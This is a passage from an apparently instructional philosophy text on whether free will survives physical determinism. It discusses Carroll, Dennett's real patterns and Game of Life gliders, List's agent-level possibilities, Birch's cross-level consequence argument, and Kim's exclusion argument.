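Pereboom and Caruso deny that Owen deserves to suffer for the theft, but they accept that he decided to take the money. A more sweeping objection covers the decision too. If physics accounts for every movement of Owen's hands, what does anybody add by saying that he chose to move them? Applied to free will, this redundancy argument runs:

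1. An earlier physical state of the world and the laws of nature together entail every movement of Owen's body.
2. A term earns a place in our account of the world only if we would lose something by dropping it.
3. Given line 1, we would lose nothing by dropping "free will".
4. So "free will" doesn't earn a place.

Line 1 assumes determinism, but a defender of the argument doesn't need it. If the laws are probabilistic, the state and the laws entail a probability for each movement, and adding terms from outside physics won't improve on that probability. Line 2 is a version of Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more than you need, and few people on either side reject it.

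If we drop a term, we might lose the ability to state a fact that the physical facts leave open, to predict something that physics could not predict even in principle, or to explain something. Even if a term adds no such facts or predictions, we might still need it to explain what happened.

Talk of choices adds no new facts to a complete physical description unless physics is wrong about brains. If Ruth's decision supervenes on the physical facts, those facts settle what she decided. Anyone who thinks decisions add something further needs strong emergence, in which a whole has powers that nobody could derive, even in principle, from its parts and their laws. Carroll and Parola (2024) explain in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that a brain contains electrons, quarks and photons, and that quantum field theory predicts how any given state of them will change. If a decision made a difference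 that the particles and their laws don't already make, those predictions would fail inside brains. Carroll and Parola find this conceivable but hard to imagine in detail. A libertarian who thinks that choices redirect particles can accept this consequence, but should then give physicists some idea of where to look for the failures.

### As real as baseball

If a complete physical description made talk of choices redundant, it would make talk of many other things redundant too. Baseball, for example, doesn't appear in the Standard Model, the physicists' theory of the known particles. In *Free Will Is as Real as Baseball*, Carroll (2011) points out that somebody could describe a game by listing the quantum state of every particle in the players, the bat and the ball. But he argues that a definition of "exist" that excludes baseball is too narrow. Likewise, we can describe the air in a room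 molecule by molecule or by its temperature and pressure. The molecular description applies in more circumstances, but where both apply, Carroll sees no reason to call temperature unreal. He therefore asks about free will, "does the best theory of human beings include an element of free choice?"

Not every higher-level word is as good as "temperature". Carroll and Parola's test compares two ways of predicting the temperature and pressure of air a minute from now. One starts with the exact state of the air, lets every molecule move for a minute, and then works out the temperature and pressure. The other works them out at the start and uses only the laws of thermodynamics to predict their later values. If the two results agree, at least approximately, the higher-level theory emerges from the lower one.

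In the lamp world, state 100 changes to 001, which has one lamp lit, but 010 changes to 101, which has two. Someone who knows only that one lamp is lit therefore can't tell how many will be lit next. Throwing away information usually ruins prediction in this way, so when a coarse-grained description still allows prediction, that is a substantial fact about the underlying physics.

Baseball and temperature show that a thing can exist without appearing in physics, but this alone doesn't show that free will exists. Astrological influence doesn't appear in physics either, and it doesn't exist. Physicists can identify the feature of molecules that determines temperature, whereas philosophers disagree about which feature of a person would amount to free will. Carroll concedes that free will might be compatible with physics and still not belong in the best account of human behaviour. He suspects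 it does belong, but says he could change his mind.

### Gliders

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) offers a way to tell useful higher-level talk from astrology. Its example is a grid of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, except for a few dots that are the wrong colour. Describing the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the alternating pattern and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Pure noise contains no real pattern because it has no shorter description.

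Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Its world is a grid of square cells, each on or off, and each with eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step:

- a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on;
- a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is;
- every other cell will be off.

Here is what the rule does to one arrangement of five cells, with # for on:

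```
Step 0    Step 1    Step 2    Step 3    Step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

At step 4 the original shape reappears, one cell further down and one further right. Enthusiasts call it a glider. Because the shape repeats, it will keep moving diagonally until it meets something.

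Suppose you want to know where the glider will be after 4,000 steps. Working cell by cell, you would update at least the 25 cells in and around it at every step. That is 100,000 updates, each with eight neighbours to count. Someone with the concept of a glider can divide 4,000 by four and know that it will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right.

The rule of Conway's Game of Life is the complete physics of its world, and it has no terms for gliders or motion. Cells stay where they are and turn on or off. At a higher level, objects such as gliders move and keep their identity while they change shape. Other objects, called "eaters", destroy a glider in four steps and then repair themselves. Generalisations about these objects hold only under certain conditions, because stray debris can wreck a glider or an eater.

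Dennett extends this example to a chess player. Gliders can carry signals, so in principle someone could build a computer from them and run a chess program on it. A self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would take about ten trillion cells, and a screen showing each cell a millimetre wide would be three kilometres across. To predict the chess computer's next move, you could calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or you could spend a few minutes finding the best move on the board and predict that, which would usually be right.

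Predicting what people do without using physics saves similar effort. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck. To predict it from physics, you would have to follow the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. Astrology also has an elaborate vocabulary, but Dennett notes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on its patterns.

### Prediction in principle, and explanation

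The redundancy argument is still right that, in principle, prediction needs only the physical description. Someone who applied the rule of Conway's Game of Life for long enough would predict every glider without the concept of a glider, and Laplace's demon could predict Ruth's email without the concept of a job.

The demon might not find the prediction easy, though. Bedau (in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*) calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating what they do step by step. His example is another five-cell arrangement, the R pentomino, which throws off gliders and debris unpredictably. The only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. A calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human would still have to go through the same steps. If Ruth's deliberation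 is like this, the demon would have to work through her whole evening to learn how it ended. But it could do that in terms of particles, so weak emergence alone doesn't mean that talk of decisions can predict anything physics can't.

Talk of choices can still help explain what people do. List (2022), in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, describes asking one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, asking another to go to King's Cross. Both trips succeed. The drivers' nerve signals, the cars and the routes are all different, so it would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two events have in common. It is easy to say in terms of persons, since each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

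Ruth could have accepted the hospital's offer by email, phone or letter. Typing and speaking are very different physical movements, but her wish to live near her father explains her acceptance in every case. The demon could calculate what she would have done with the internet down, and with the phone lines down as well. To say what all those calculations had in common, it would need a term that applied exactly when someone accepts an offer, which would be the concept of accepting an offer under another name.

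So line 3 is false if we replace "free will" with "decision" or "reason". A critic may reply that only creatures with limited minds need such explanations. On Dennett's account, though, the shorter description exists even if nobody finds it, just as gliders would exist on a grid that no one was watching.

Dennett accepts that two people can describe the same data by different patterns, each with its own errors, and both do much better than chance. One friend might explain Ruth's life by her loyalty and another by her fear of change, and they might predict equally well overall while disagreeing about particular cases. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which friend is right. Decisions and reasons may therefore be real but less definite than particles.

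### From "decision" to "free will"

The redundancy argument is harder to answer if we keep "decision", "reason" and "option" and drop only "free will". Would we lose anything?

List's argument is the most direct attempt to get from the sciences of human behaviour to free will itself. He defines free will as having three things: goals and intentions, alternative possibilities to choose from, and control of one's actions by one's mental states. The argument has two premises:

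1. Our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents who have all three. We can't do without this depiction, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
2. If our best explanations can't do without something, and it is compatible with the rest of science, we have good reason, at least for now, to think it real.

List compares the sceptic about free will to someone who finds no mention of unemployment in quantum mechanics and concludes that nobody is unemployed. Economists need the concept of unemployment, and whether anyone is unemployed is a question for economics.

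Premise 1 is strongest for goals and intentions. To explain why some people vote for populist parties, social scientists have to refer to what voters want and believe. The premise is more doubtful for alternative possibilities. List (2024) defends it in *Decision theory presupposes free will* with the example of a woman choosing fruit. She takes the apple when she can have an apple, a banana or a coconut, and the banana when she can have a banana or a coconut. Economists explain both choices by supposing that she ranks the apple first and the banana second. If only the fruit she took was ever possible, they would instead have the odd task of explaining why the apple is the only possible fruit when three falsely appear to be possible.

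However, an economist could mean something weaker by "can have", namely that the woman would get the banana if she reached for it, as in the conditional analysis. That may be all the economist needs to rank her preferences. List rejects such conditional readings because he thinks they water down free will, but a reading too weak for free will could still be enough for economics.

Premise 2 seems to have counterexamples. Economists often assume perfectly rational buyers with perfect information, and engineers treat water as continuous, but nobody concludes that such buyers exist or that water has no molecules. List can answer that these assumptions aren't compatible with the rest of science, because they conflict with what psychologists and chemists know. Alternative possibilities must then be compatible with the rest of science too, and List's claim that options exist at the level of persons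 is meant to show that they are. Without that claim, his argument supports intentions and decisions better than it supports free will as he defines it.

In an interview with John Horgan (*Free Will Is Real*), List accepts that if scientists established strict determinism in psychology, rather than in physics, it would be evidence against free will.

Even if the argument succeeds, "free will" only names the combination of intention, alternatives and control. List can accept this, because a name for a combination can still be useful. Economists find the word "unemployment" useful, though unemployment is just people being without work and looking for it.

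### Four signatures

We can test whether "free will" is useful in the same way by comparing people who do the same thing in different circumstances. Colin and Marta each own a café, and they sign identical contracts to sell to the same buyer. Colin signs because he wants to retire, and Marta because the buyer has told her that her café will burn down if she doesn't. Bea, a third owner, sells because her bank will otherwise lawfully take her café over an unpaid loan. Dev, a fourth, refuses to sell, so the buyer grips his hand and forces the pen across the page.

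| | Decided to sign? | Reason | Of their own free will? | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | Yes | Wants to retire | Yes | Valid |
| Marta | Yes | Fears losing the café | No | She can cancel it |
| Bea | Yes | Fears losing the café | Most people would say yes | Valid |
| Dev | No | None | No | Void from the start |

A full physical description would include every difference between the four people, such as the sound waves from the buyer's threat. But physics has no term that would group a spoken threat with a written one, or either with a threat made using a photograph of the café and a box of matches. "Decision" separates Dev from the others, and "reason" separates Colin from Marta. Neither word separates Marta from Bea, since both decide to sign because they are afraid.

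Lawyers have long worked on this problem. One definition of duress, which a New Jersey court called "very good", covered circumstances that deprive a person "of the exercise of free will" (Chest of Books, *Gradual Enlargement Of Duress*). But Marta can still decide. Wharton, in *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts*, had already observed that a person under duress doesn't become "a mere automaton", and that courts had upheld many contracts that people signed out of fear. Kostritsky, in *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases*, distinguishes theories on which the threat overbears the victim's will from theories that apply a moral standard.

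The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, states the modern rule without mentioning free will. A victim can cancel an agreement if an improper threat led her to make it and left her no reasonable alternative. Marta can cancel hers because threatening arson is improper, but Bea can't because the bank is entitled to its money. Varsity Tutors' notes for American bar exams distinguish both cases from ones like Dev's, where there is no agreement to cancel.

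Marta's case therefore differs from Bea's in the words "threat" and "improper". "Improper" involves a judgement about what the buyer had a right to do, which is neither physics nor a further fact about Marta's state of mind. "Not of her own free will" sums up that judgement and also covers Dev, sleepwalkers and people under hypnosis. We could drop the phrase and list the cases, but our sentences would be longer.

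Dennett compares two mathematical points to show when a summary of this kind is worth having. One is an object's centre of gravity, and the other is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. He can define both exactly, but only the centre of gravity helps anyone predict anything. The everyday phrase "of her own free will" is more like the centre of gravity. If you know that Colin sold freely and Marta didn't, you can expect him to hand over the keys and her to go to the police as soon as she feels safe.

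This defends only the everyday meaning of "free will." The term can also mean the ability to do otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed. If determinism is true, neither Colin nor Marta has that ability, so it can't explain any difference between them. In that sense, "free will" would be redundant unless it added facts about what happens in the world.

### What Coyne and Hossenfelder still deny

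The sceptics who make the redundancy argument in public mostly have that second sense in mind. In her Backreaction post *You don't have free will, but don't worry* (2020), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder defines free will as the idea that several futures are now possible and that your will helps to select which one becomes real. She thinks this is how most people understand the term, and calls the idea incompatible with the laws of nature and "entirely meaningless".

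But Hossenfelder still accepts that people make decisions. On her account, when someone makes a decision, their brain runs a calculation, and they don't know the result until it finishes. The result is determined, "but you still have to do the thinking". She lets people keep free will as a "thinking aid". They are also free to redefine it to fit physics, though she will go on complaining of "verbal acrobatics" if they do.

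The biologist Jerry Coyne takes a similar view in a reply to Carroll on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He agrees that we talk as if we had free will and has "no real problem" with Carroll's version as everyday speech. But he asks Carroll whether, on the physical level, we could have done anything other than what we did. Coyne says his friends are astonished to hear that they couldn't have acted differently, and that being told they could have "given what you know" wouldn't satisfy them.

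Coyne also objects to Carroll's position. According to Coyne, Carroll admits that free will "would go away" if we could predict perfectly what we would do. Coyne replies that brain scans can already predict very simple choices between two options seven to ten seconds in advance, so free will of this kind will shrink as neuroscience improves. This is a serious objection to any view on which free will consists in our ignorance. It doesn't affect Dennett's patterns, because gliders still exist in the Game of Life even when a player knows the state of every cell.

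When Coyne adds that "there's nothing new happening at those higher levels", he is right about facts and about prediction in principle, but he doesn't say how a physicist would explain what the two taxi drivers had in common. Carroll's comparison with baseball, however, can't give Coyne's friends back what they thought they had. Baseball is real because it is useful to describe people as playing it, and nobody thought a batter could suspend the laws of motion. Some people do seem to think something like that about their choices, though the surveys leave it unclear how many.

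The disagreement affects how Owen should be treated. Carroll writes that rational agents who make wrong decisions "deserve to be punished". Coyne holds people responsible but denies that they are *morally* responsible, and compares offenders to broken cars, which we repair or take off the road but don't beat with a sledgehammer. The comparison is too simple even by his own account, since he thinks that reproaching yourself can help to rewire your brain, and a car can't do anything similar. Unlike a car, Owen can understand why the patients needed the money, and that difference remains whatever physics discovers. But it shows only that there is some point in arguing with him. Carroll would need a further argument to show that Owen deserves to be punished, because describing him as a rational agent could be the best way to predict and explain what he does without settling what he deserves.

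## Can options be open to a person when physics allows only one future?

Coyne asked Carroll whether, on the physical level, we could ever have done anything other than what we did. Christian List's answer is that we couldn't have if determinism is true, but that this doesn't settle what was possible for us as people. Physics may allow only one future while the best description of people and their choices allows several. List thinks we should use the description of people when we ask what Ruth was able to do on Thursday evening.

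List calls this position "compatibilist libertarianism". It combines the libertarian view that free will requires real alternatives with the compatibilist view that people could have free will in a physically deterministic world. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) calls his three conditions for free will *intentional agency* (pursuing goals on the basis of beliefs and desires), *alternative possibilities*, and *causal control* (having mental states that make the difference to what one does).

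Determinism most obviously threatens alternative possibilities. Some compatibilists respond that free will doesn't require them. They cite Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church told him to recant, yet seems to have acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

List also refuses to weaken the condition in the way the conditional analysis does. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2012) adapts a test from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose you don't try to do something, and if you don't try, you can't do it. It follows that you can't do it, but not that you would fail if you tried. So "you can" doesn't mean "you would succeed if you tried". List rejects the dispositional account too, because a pianist who freezes at auditions still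 has the disposition to play well.

List takes "Ruth could have accepted the bank's offer" to mean simply that it was possible for her to accept it. Determinism implies that only one future is *physically* possible. To conclude that only one action was possible *for Ruth*, an incompatibilist must also assume that if only one future is physically possible, only one course of action is possible for the agent. List argues that this assumption is false.

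### Four histories of one evening

The lamp world shows how it could be false. That world is deterministic when described lamp by lamp, but indeterministic when described only by the number of lit lamps, because the current number doesn't determine the next number. List's model treats people in a similar way.

A *physical history* specifies a complete physical state for every time, and the laws of physics allow some histories and exclude others. Determinism is true if any two allowed histories that are the same up to some time are also the same afterward.

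The second ingredient is a coarse-graining map, which List calls σ (sigma). It assigns each physical state exactly one agent-level state, which covers what people think, want and do, and their large-scale surroundings. The agent level therefore supervenes on the physical. But many physical states can share an agent-level state, since moving one electron in Ruth's kitchen needn't change anything she wants or does. Applying σ to each moment of a physical history gives an agent-level history.

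Finally, List defines an action as possible for an agent at a given time if she performs it in at least one agent-level history that matches the actual agent-level history up to that time. Physical possibility has the same definition, with physical histories in place of agent-level ones.

Suppose the laws allow only four histories of Ruth's Thursday evening. In the table, the letters stand for complete physical states, and the words describe the agent-level states that σ assigns to them.

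| History | 7 pm | 9 pm | 10 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (actual) | *a*₁: has both offers | *a*₂: has finished her list, undecided | *a*₃: accepts the hospital's offer |
| B | *b*₁: has both offers | *b*₂: has finished her list, undecided | *b*₃: accepts the bank's offer |
| C | *c*₁: has both offers | *c*₂: the bank has withdrawn | *c*₃: accepts the hospital's offer |
| D | *d*₁: has both offers | *d*₂: the hospital has withdrawn | *d*₃: accepts the bank's offer |

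All twelve physical states are different, so no two histories share one, and determinism is true. Anyone who knew the laws and knew that the world was in state *a*₁ at seven o'clock could work out that Ruth would accept the hospital's offer at ten.

At the agent level, all four histories match at seven. By nine, C and D have diverged, but A and B still match, and they diverge only at ten. So at nine in the actual history, it is possible for Ruth to accept the hospital's offer, because she does so in A, and the bank's, because she does so in B. In C, it is impossible at nine for her to accept the bank's offer, which is the right answer, since the bank has withdrawn it.

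The definition also correctly implies that Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, does not have the option of picking up the blond puppy. Her condition is part of her agent-level state, so she has it in every history that matches the actual one up to her choice, and she does not pick up the puppy in any of them.

The model proves that physical determinism, supervenience and branching at the agent level are consistent with one another. Whether people really have options depends on the map. If the best psychology had to distinguish *a*₂ from *b*₂, perhaps because Ruth was slightly more worried about her father in *a*₂, then A and B would no longer match at nine and she would have only one option. This is why List regards determinism in psychology, but not in physics, as a threat to free will. *Agential possibilities* (List 2023) argues that it isn't meaningful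 to ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level.

### Wiggle room

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett had earlier suggested a similar idea in "Who's Afraid of Determinism?" What was possible depends on which possible worlds we consider. Their "narrow" method considers only worlds exactly like ours, and if determinism is true, Ruth accepts the hospital's offer in all of them. Their "broad" method also considers worlds that differ slightly from ours. On the broad method, Ruth could have accepted the bank's offer if she accepts it in one of those nearby worlds.

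List acknowledges a large debt to Dennett but suggests that this approach may seem somewhat ad hoc. It needs a rule for how much a world may differ, and in what respects. If a world may differ in how much Ruth cares about her father, then "she could have accepted the bank's offer" means only that a slightly different Ruth might have accepted it, which is close to the conditional analysis. Under List's map, the physical details may differ in any way that leaves the agent-level history up to the choice unchanged, so Ruth has the same beliefs and desires at nine o'clock in B as in A.

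List also insists throughout that free will requires alternative possibilities, whereas Dennett sometimes did without them. Dennett used Luther's case to argue that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

Critics most often object that Ruth seems to have options only because we don't know her exact physical state. At nine o'clock the world was in state *a*₂, which leads to the hospital, and it was never in *b*₂. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, compare her to someone playing a video game who seems able to reach either of two later stages. Either of two strings of code could produce the current stage, but the string actually running leads to only one later stage. They argue that a player who discovered this would rightly conclude that there had never been a genuine alternative.

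List replies that agent-level indeterminism means only that the agent-level state doesn't fix what happens next. Objecting that the physical state does fix it just restates the assumption of physical determinism, which is consistent with his claim.

He also denies that the options in theories of choice are ones people merely imagine they have. Decision theorists distinguish all the options available to a person from the "consideration set", which contains only those the person pays attention to.

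Another reply concerns the idea that physics settles whether the world is deterministic. List and Marcus Pivato showed that a world could consistently have no lowest level of description, and be deterministic at every even-numbered level and indeterministic at every odd-numbered one. Such a world would have no bottom level to settle whether it was "really" deterministic.

List is right that this openness isn't ignorance. The lamp law allows one lit lamp to be followed by either one or two, and it would still do so if everybody could see every lamp. But the player can restate her complaint. Once she knows the code, she may accept that her stage of the game is compatible with two later stages and still think that this is not the sort of alternative she wanted. Pointing to the world without a lowest level doesn't resolve this complaint, because her game has a level that settles everything, as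 does Ruth's world if physical determinism is true.

### Coins and weather

The definition of possibility also applies to things that aren't agents. If we describe a tossed coin only as "spinning in the air", some of the physical states that fit the description lead to heads and others to tails. So the coin could land either way, even if the laws of mechanics determine how it will land. Likewise, two Fridays could have the same weather map but different arrangements of molecules, and rain might follow only one of them.

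Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surrounding surface. When a firing produces red, List's model implies that green was possible at the level of the lights. Wright thinks we would stop saying this once a detector had measured the atom's path. He sees no principled difference between this machine and people, who are far more complex physical systems.

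List agrees that branching isn't enough for free will. Coins and lights have no beliefs or goals, so they lack intentional agency and causal control. He also says that the indeterminism in theories of human action is different from randomness. These theories describe options that an agent chooses from, often for reasons that others can understand, and an option can be available even if the agent is very unlikely to take it.

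This explains why coins don't have free will, but it gives alternative possibilities a smaller role. The formal definition treats Ruth and the coin alike, so the difference between them has to come from the other two conditions. List can say that an agent with goals but only one possible action would have nothing to choose between. Incompatibilists will answer that Ruth is in this position if physics allows her only one future.

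The branching also brings back the problem of luck. At nine o'clock Ruth has exactly the same psychological state in A and B, so that state doesn't explain why she accepted the hospital's offer and not the bank's. List replies that a choice is hers, and not mere luck, if she intentionally endorses the option she takes and her intention makes the difference to what she does. But Ruth forms this intention after nine, and her state at nine doesn't explain why she formed it and not an intention to accept the bank's offer.

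Kokko (2023) argues in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* that if the psychological description includes everything that matters to Ruth's decision, openness means that she might act against her own best reasons. If the description omits something, anyone who knew the missing facts could see that only one option was possible. Kokko proposes that the step from a person's reasons to her choice may be deterministic, and that the openness lies elsewhere in her psychology.

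We can use software to test whether List's conditions for free will require more than a useful description, because a program's code already gives a complete account of what it will do. List argues that deterministic code doesn't rule out free will any more than deterministic physics does. We can describe a chess program as choosing the legal move that scores highest, but we can explain it equally well as a rule that assigns a next position to each position, so List doesn't attribute free will to it, or to a thermostat. He would attribute free will to a system only if describing it as a choosing agent were clearly the better explanation, as it might be if the system were too complex for any other explanation to be practical. This seems to make free will depend on what we can explain. List replies that a successful explanation is *evidence* of a real capacity, as a driving licence is evidence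 that someone can drive. But for software, it is hard to see what the capacity could be beyond a real pattern in Dennett's sense. List's conditions exclude systems that we merely could describe as choosing, such as a thermostat, but they seem to require only that we can't do without the description.

### Does it address the original worry?

Wright's main objection is that List doesn't address the traditional problem. Social scientists need to attribute options to people to explain why they vote or shop as they do, but their theories aren't about who deserves blame. An anthropologist might explain an ancient ritual by describing the gods its participants believed in, without showing that the ritual was justified. Similarly, a theory that attributes options to Owen might explain his theft without showing that they are the kind of options he would need to deserve blame.

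In correspondence with Wright, List replied that agency and responsibility both belong to the agent level, so we should look for the conditions of responsibility there. Wright agrees that debates about responsibility use agent-level language, but points out that people who use it may still be committed to a condition that determinism rules out. List's 2025 paper partly accepts a gap between free will and responsibility. It treats free will as a descriptive notion and moral responsibility as a normative one, and holds that free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

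Cyr and Gilley raise a different objection, which the table of Ruth's evening illustrates. B already differs physically from A at seven o'clock, before Ruth has finished her list. So if she had accepted the bank's offer, either the physical past or the laws would have been different. Other compatibilists openly accept one of these consequences and defend it. Cyr and Gilley argue that List must also accept one of them, though he doesn't say so, and that he doesn't explain why his position is preferable.

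Peck (2018) concludes in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List's possibilities are hypothetical, although List set out to avoid hypothetical readings of "could".

List's account has an advantage over merely saying that the past would have been different. Everything about the past that Ruth could have had as a reason stays the same, including her father's company, the bank's salary and what her friend said on the phone. Only details that make no difference at the agent level have to change. An incompatibilist will reply that those details are still part of the past, and that Ruth had no choice about them.

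### Birch's cross-level argument

Graham (2020) praised List's *Why Free Will Is Real* in a review but complained that it didn't discuss the consequence argument, which is the main reason most incompatibilists today think determinism rules out alternatives. List responds to that argument in a separate paper, *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), claiming that it rests on a category mistake because "nobody has a choice about" belongs to the agent level, while statements about the early universe and the laws of physics belong to the physical level.

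Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, answers by rebuilding the argument with both levels in it. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, first objects that List's definition begs the question. By requiring a match only with the agent-level past, it assumes that the physical past doesn't limit what people can do, which is the point in dispute. Birch therefore leaves open which agent-level histories are possible for an agent, and makes three additions:

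- A *world* is a pair consisting of a physical history and an agent-level history.
- Under the **bridging principle**, a world is open to an agent at a time if and only if its agent-level history is open to her and its physical history matches the actual one up to that time.
- N*p* now means that *p* is true in every world open to the agent.

As in the original argument, let *H* describe the early state of the universe, *L* the laws of physics, and *P* Ruth's acceptance of the hospital's offer. Let *M* be the statement that σ correctly links the two levels. The symbol □ now means "true in every pair of histories, at all times".

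| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((*H* & *L* & *M*) → *P*) | Determinism and supervenience |
| 2 | □(*H* → (*L* → (*M* → *P*))) | Line 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(*H* → (*L* → (*M* → *P*))) | Line 2, by Alpha |
| 4 | N*H* | Premise: fixed past |
| 5 | N(*L* → (*M* → *P*)) | Lines 3 and 4, by Beta |
| 6 | N*L* | Premise: fixed laws |
| 7 | N(*M* → *P*) | Lines 5 and 6, by Beta |
| 8 | N*M* | Premise: fixed mapping |
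| 9 | N*P* | Lines 7 and 8, by Beta |

Line 9 means that, given her actual past, accepting the bank's offer was not possible for Ruth even as an agent.

Alpha and Beta are valid on this definition of N, so the untossed coin is not a counterexample. Line 4 follows from the bridging principle, because every open world shares the actual physical past. Line 6 is the premise about the laws that Lewis disputed in the original argument. Line 8 is new, and it rules out Ruth deciding differently while all the physical facts and the laws stay the same. List can hardly reject line 8, since his own view relies on supervenience.

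That leaves the bridging principle, which in Ruth's case excludes B at nine o'clock because B's physical past differs from A's. Birch admits that a compatibilist can avoid this result by denying the principle, but expects many to be reluctant, since they accept that nothing physically impossible is possible for a person.

Birch expects List to object that the principle changes the meaning of the agent-level "can". Birch replies that we already apply "can" to physical events, as when someone says she can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating. He adds that ordinary usage shouldn't dictate how philosophers build formal frameworks.

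The charge of a category mistake looks weak. If it were always a mistake to combine the agent level and the physical level in one statement, List couldn't say that the agent level supervenes on the physical. According to Wright, List allows statements that join the levels with "and" or "if", and objects only to putting a physical statement inside "nobody has a choice about". But Cyr and Gilley point out that someone who presses the button at a particle collider may well have a choice about whether an electron is there.

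List can still consistently deny the bridging principle, as his model shows. He must then say that it was possible at nine o'clock for Ruth to accept the bank's offer, even though the actual physical past and the laws together ruled it out. He supports this by pointing to the social sciences, which explain what people do without holding every particle fixed. An incompatibilist can accept these explanations and still agree with Ginet that people are free only to add to the actual past, including its particles.

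## Do decisions cause actions, or does the brain's physics do all the work?

List's third condition for free will is causal control. Even if Ruth could have accepted the bank's offer, that would mean little if her decision had no effect on what her fingers typed. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, says his choice of coffee over tea was "made for me by events in my brain".

The best-known argument that the brain's physical processes leave no causal role for the mind comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who was writing about mental states in general. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) restate it as an argument against free will and then try to answer it.

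### The exclusion argument

1. An act is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Any event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause occurring at the same time.
3. Mental states supervene on physical states but are not identical to them.
4. If an event has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else occurring at the same time causes it, unless the event is overdetermined.
5. So there are no free acts.

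Line 2 is the principle of physical completeness. An event is overdetermined if it has two unconnected causes, each enough to produce it alone, as when two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment.

Suppose Ruth accepted the hospital's offer freely. By line 1, her intention to accept caused the email. By line 2, some physical state, presumably of her brain, was also sufficient for the email. By line 3, the intention and the brain state are two different things. They aren't independent causes like the two assassins, though, because the brain state guarantees the intention. So by line 4 the intention didn't cause the email, which contradicts line 1.

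The argument doesn't assume determinism. Line 2 allows some events to have no cause, and List and Menzies also give a version in which causes only make their effects highly probable.

Kim's own solution was to reject line 3. If Ruth's intention is just a state of her brain, her action has only one cause. But many different brain states seem able to realise the same intention. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, by List and Menzies, describes experiments in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets. A computer program predicted the target correctly 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program used the neurons' average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing have the same average. So a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit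 can't be identical to any one sequence.

If line 1 is false, a free act could come from Ruth without coming from anything she wanted or intended. List and Menzies accept lines 1 to 3 and reject line 4.

### What makes the difference

Kim thinks of a cause as something that produces its effect, as one billiard ball sets another moving. If the neurons have already produced the movement of Ruth's fingers, her intention has nothing left to produce. List and Menzies think of a cause as something that makes a difference. On their account, C causes E if both of these conditions hold:

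- Positive condition: if C were to occur, E would occur.
- Negative condition: if C were not to occur, E would not occur.

Scientists look for causes in much this way when they test a drug by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who don't. The negative condition also explains why a sufficient condition need not be a cause. Taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for a man not to become pregnant, but it makes no difference, because he wouldn't have become pregnant anyway.

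Suppose that at ten o'clock Ruth's neurons could have fired in any of five patterns:

| Firing pattern | What Ruth intends | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| N1 (actual) | To accept the hospital's offer | Emails the hospital |
| N2 | To accept the hospital's offer | Emails the hospital |
| N3 | To accept the hospital's offer | Emails the hospital |
| N4 | To accept the bank's offer | Emails the bank |
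| N5 | To sleep on it | Closes her laptop |

Her intention to accept the hospital's offer meets both conditions. She emails the hospital whenever she has it (in N1, N2 and N3) and doesn't whenever she lacks it (in N4 and N5). N1 meets the positive condition, since she emails the hospital whenever it occurs, but it fails the negative condition. If N1 had not occurred, the most similar alternatives would have been N2 and N3, which differ from it by a few firings, and she would still have emailed the hospital. So the intention, rather than N1, made the difference, and line 4 is false.

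List and Menzies compare this to a flask that breaks because the water in it is boiling. The exact motion of the molecules was enough to break the flask, but the flask would still have broken if the water had boiled with its molecules moving slightly differently.

Mental states are not always the cause. If several firing patterns could realise Ruth's nervousness, each with a slightly different electromagnetic field, then the exact value of the field depends on the pattern and not on the nervousness. Whether an intention makes the difference to an act is therefore an empirical question. List and Menzies prove that the intention alone makes the difference if the act would occur with the intention, would not occur without it, and would still have occurred under some small changes in how the brain realised the intention.

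### Do the neurons make a difference too?

N1 failed only because the test compared it with N2 and N3. The philosopher Brad Weslake thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, he describes a plant that dies because nobody waters it, but that would also have died if somebody had given it far too much water. If every alternative to a cause had to change the effect, the lack of water would not have caused the death, which is absurd. Weslake therefore requires only that *some* relevant alternative would have changed the effect. N1 passes because Ruth would have emailed the bank if N4 had occurred instead. On this view, N1 and her intention are both causes, but we mention the intention rather than N1 because the intention explains more.

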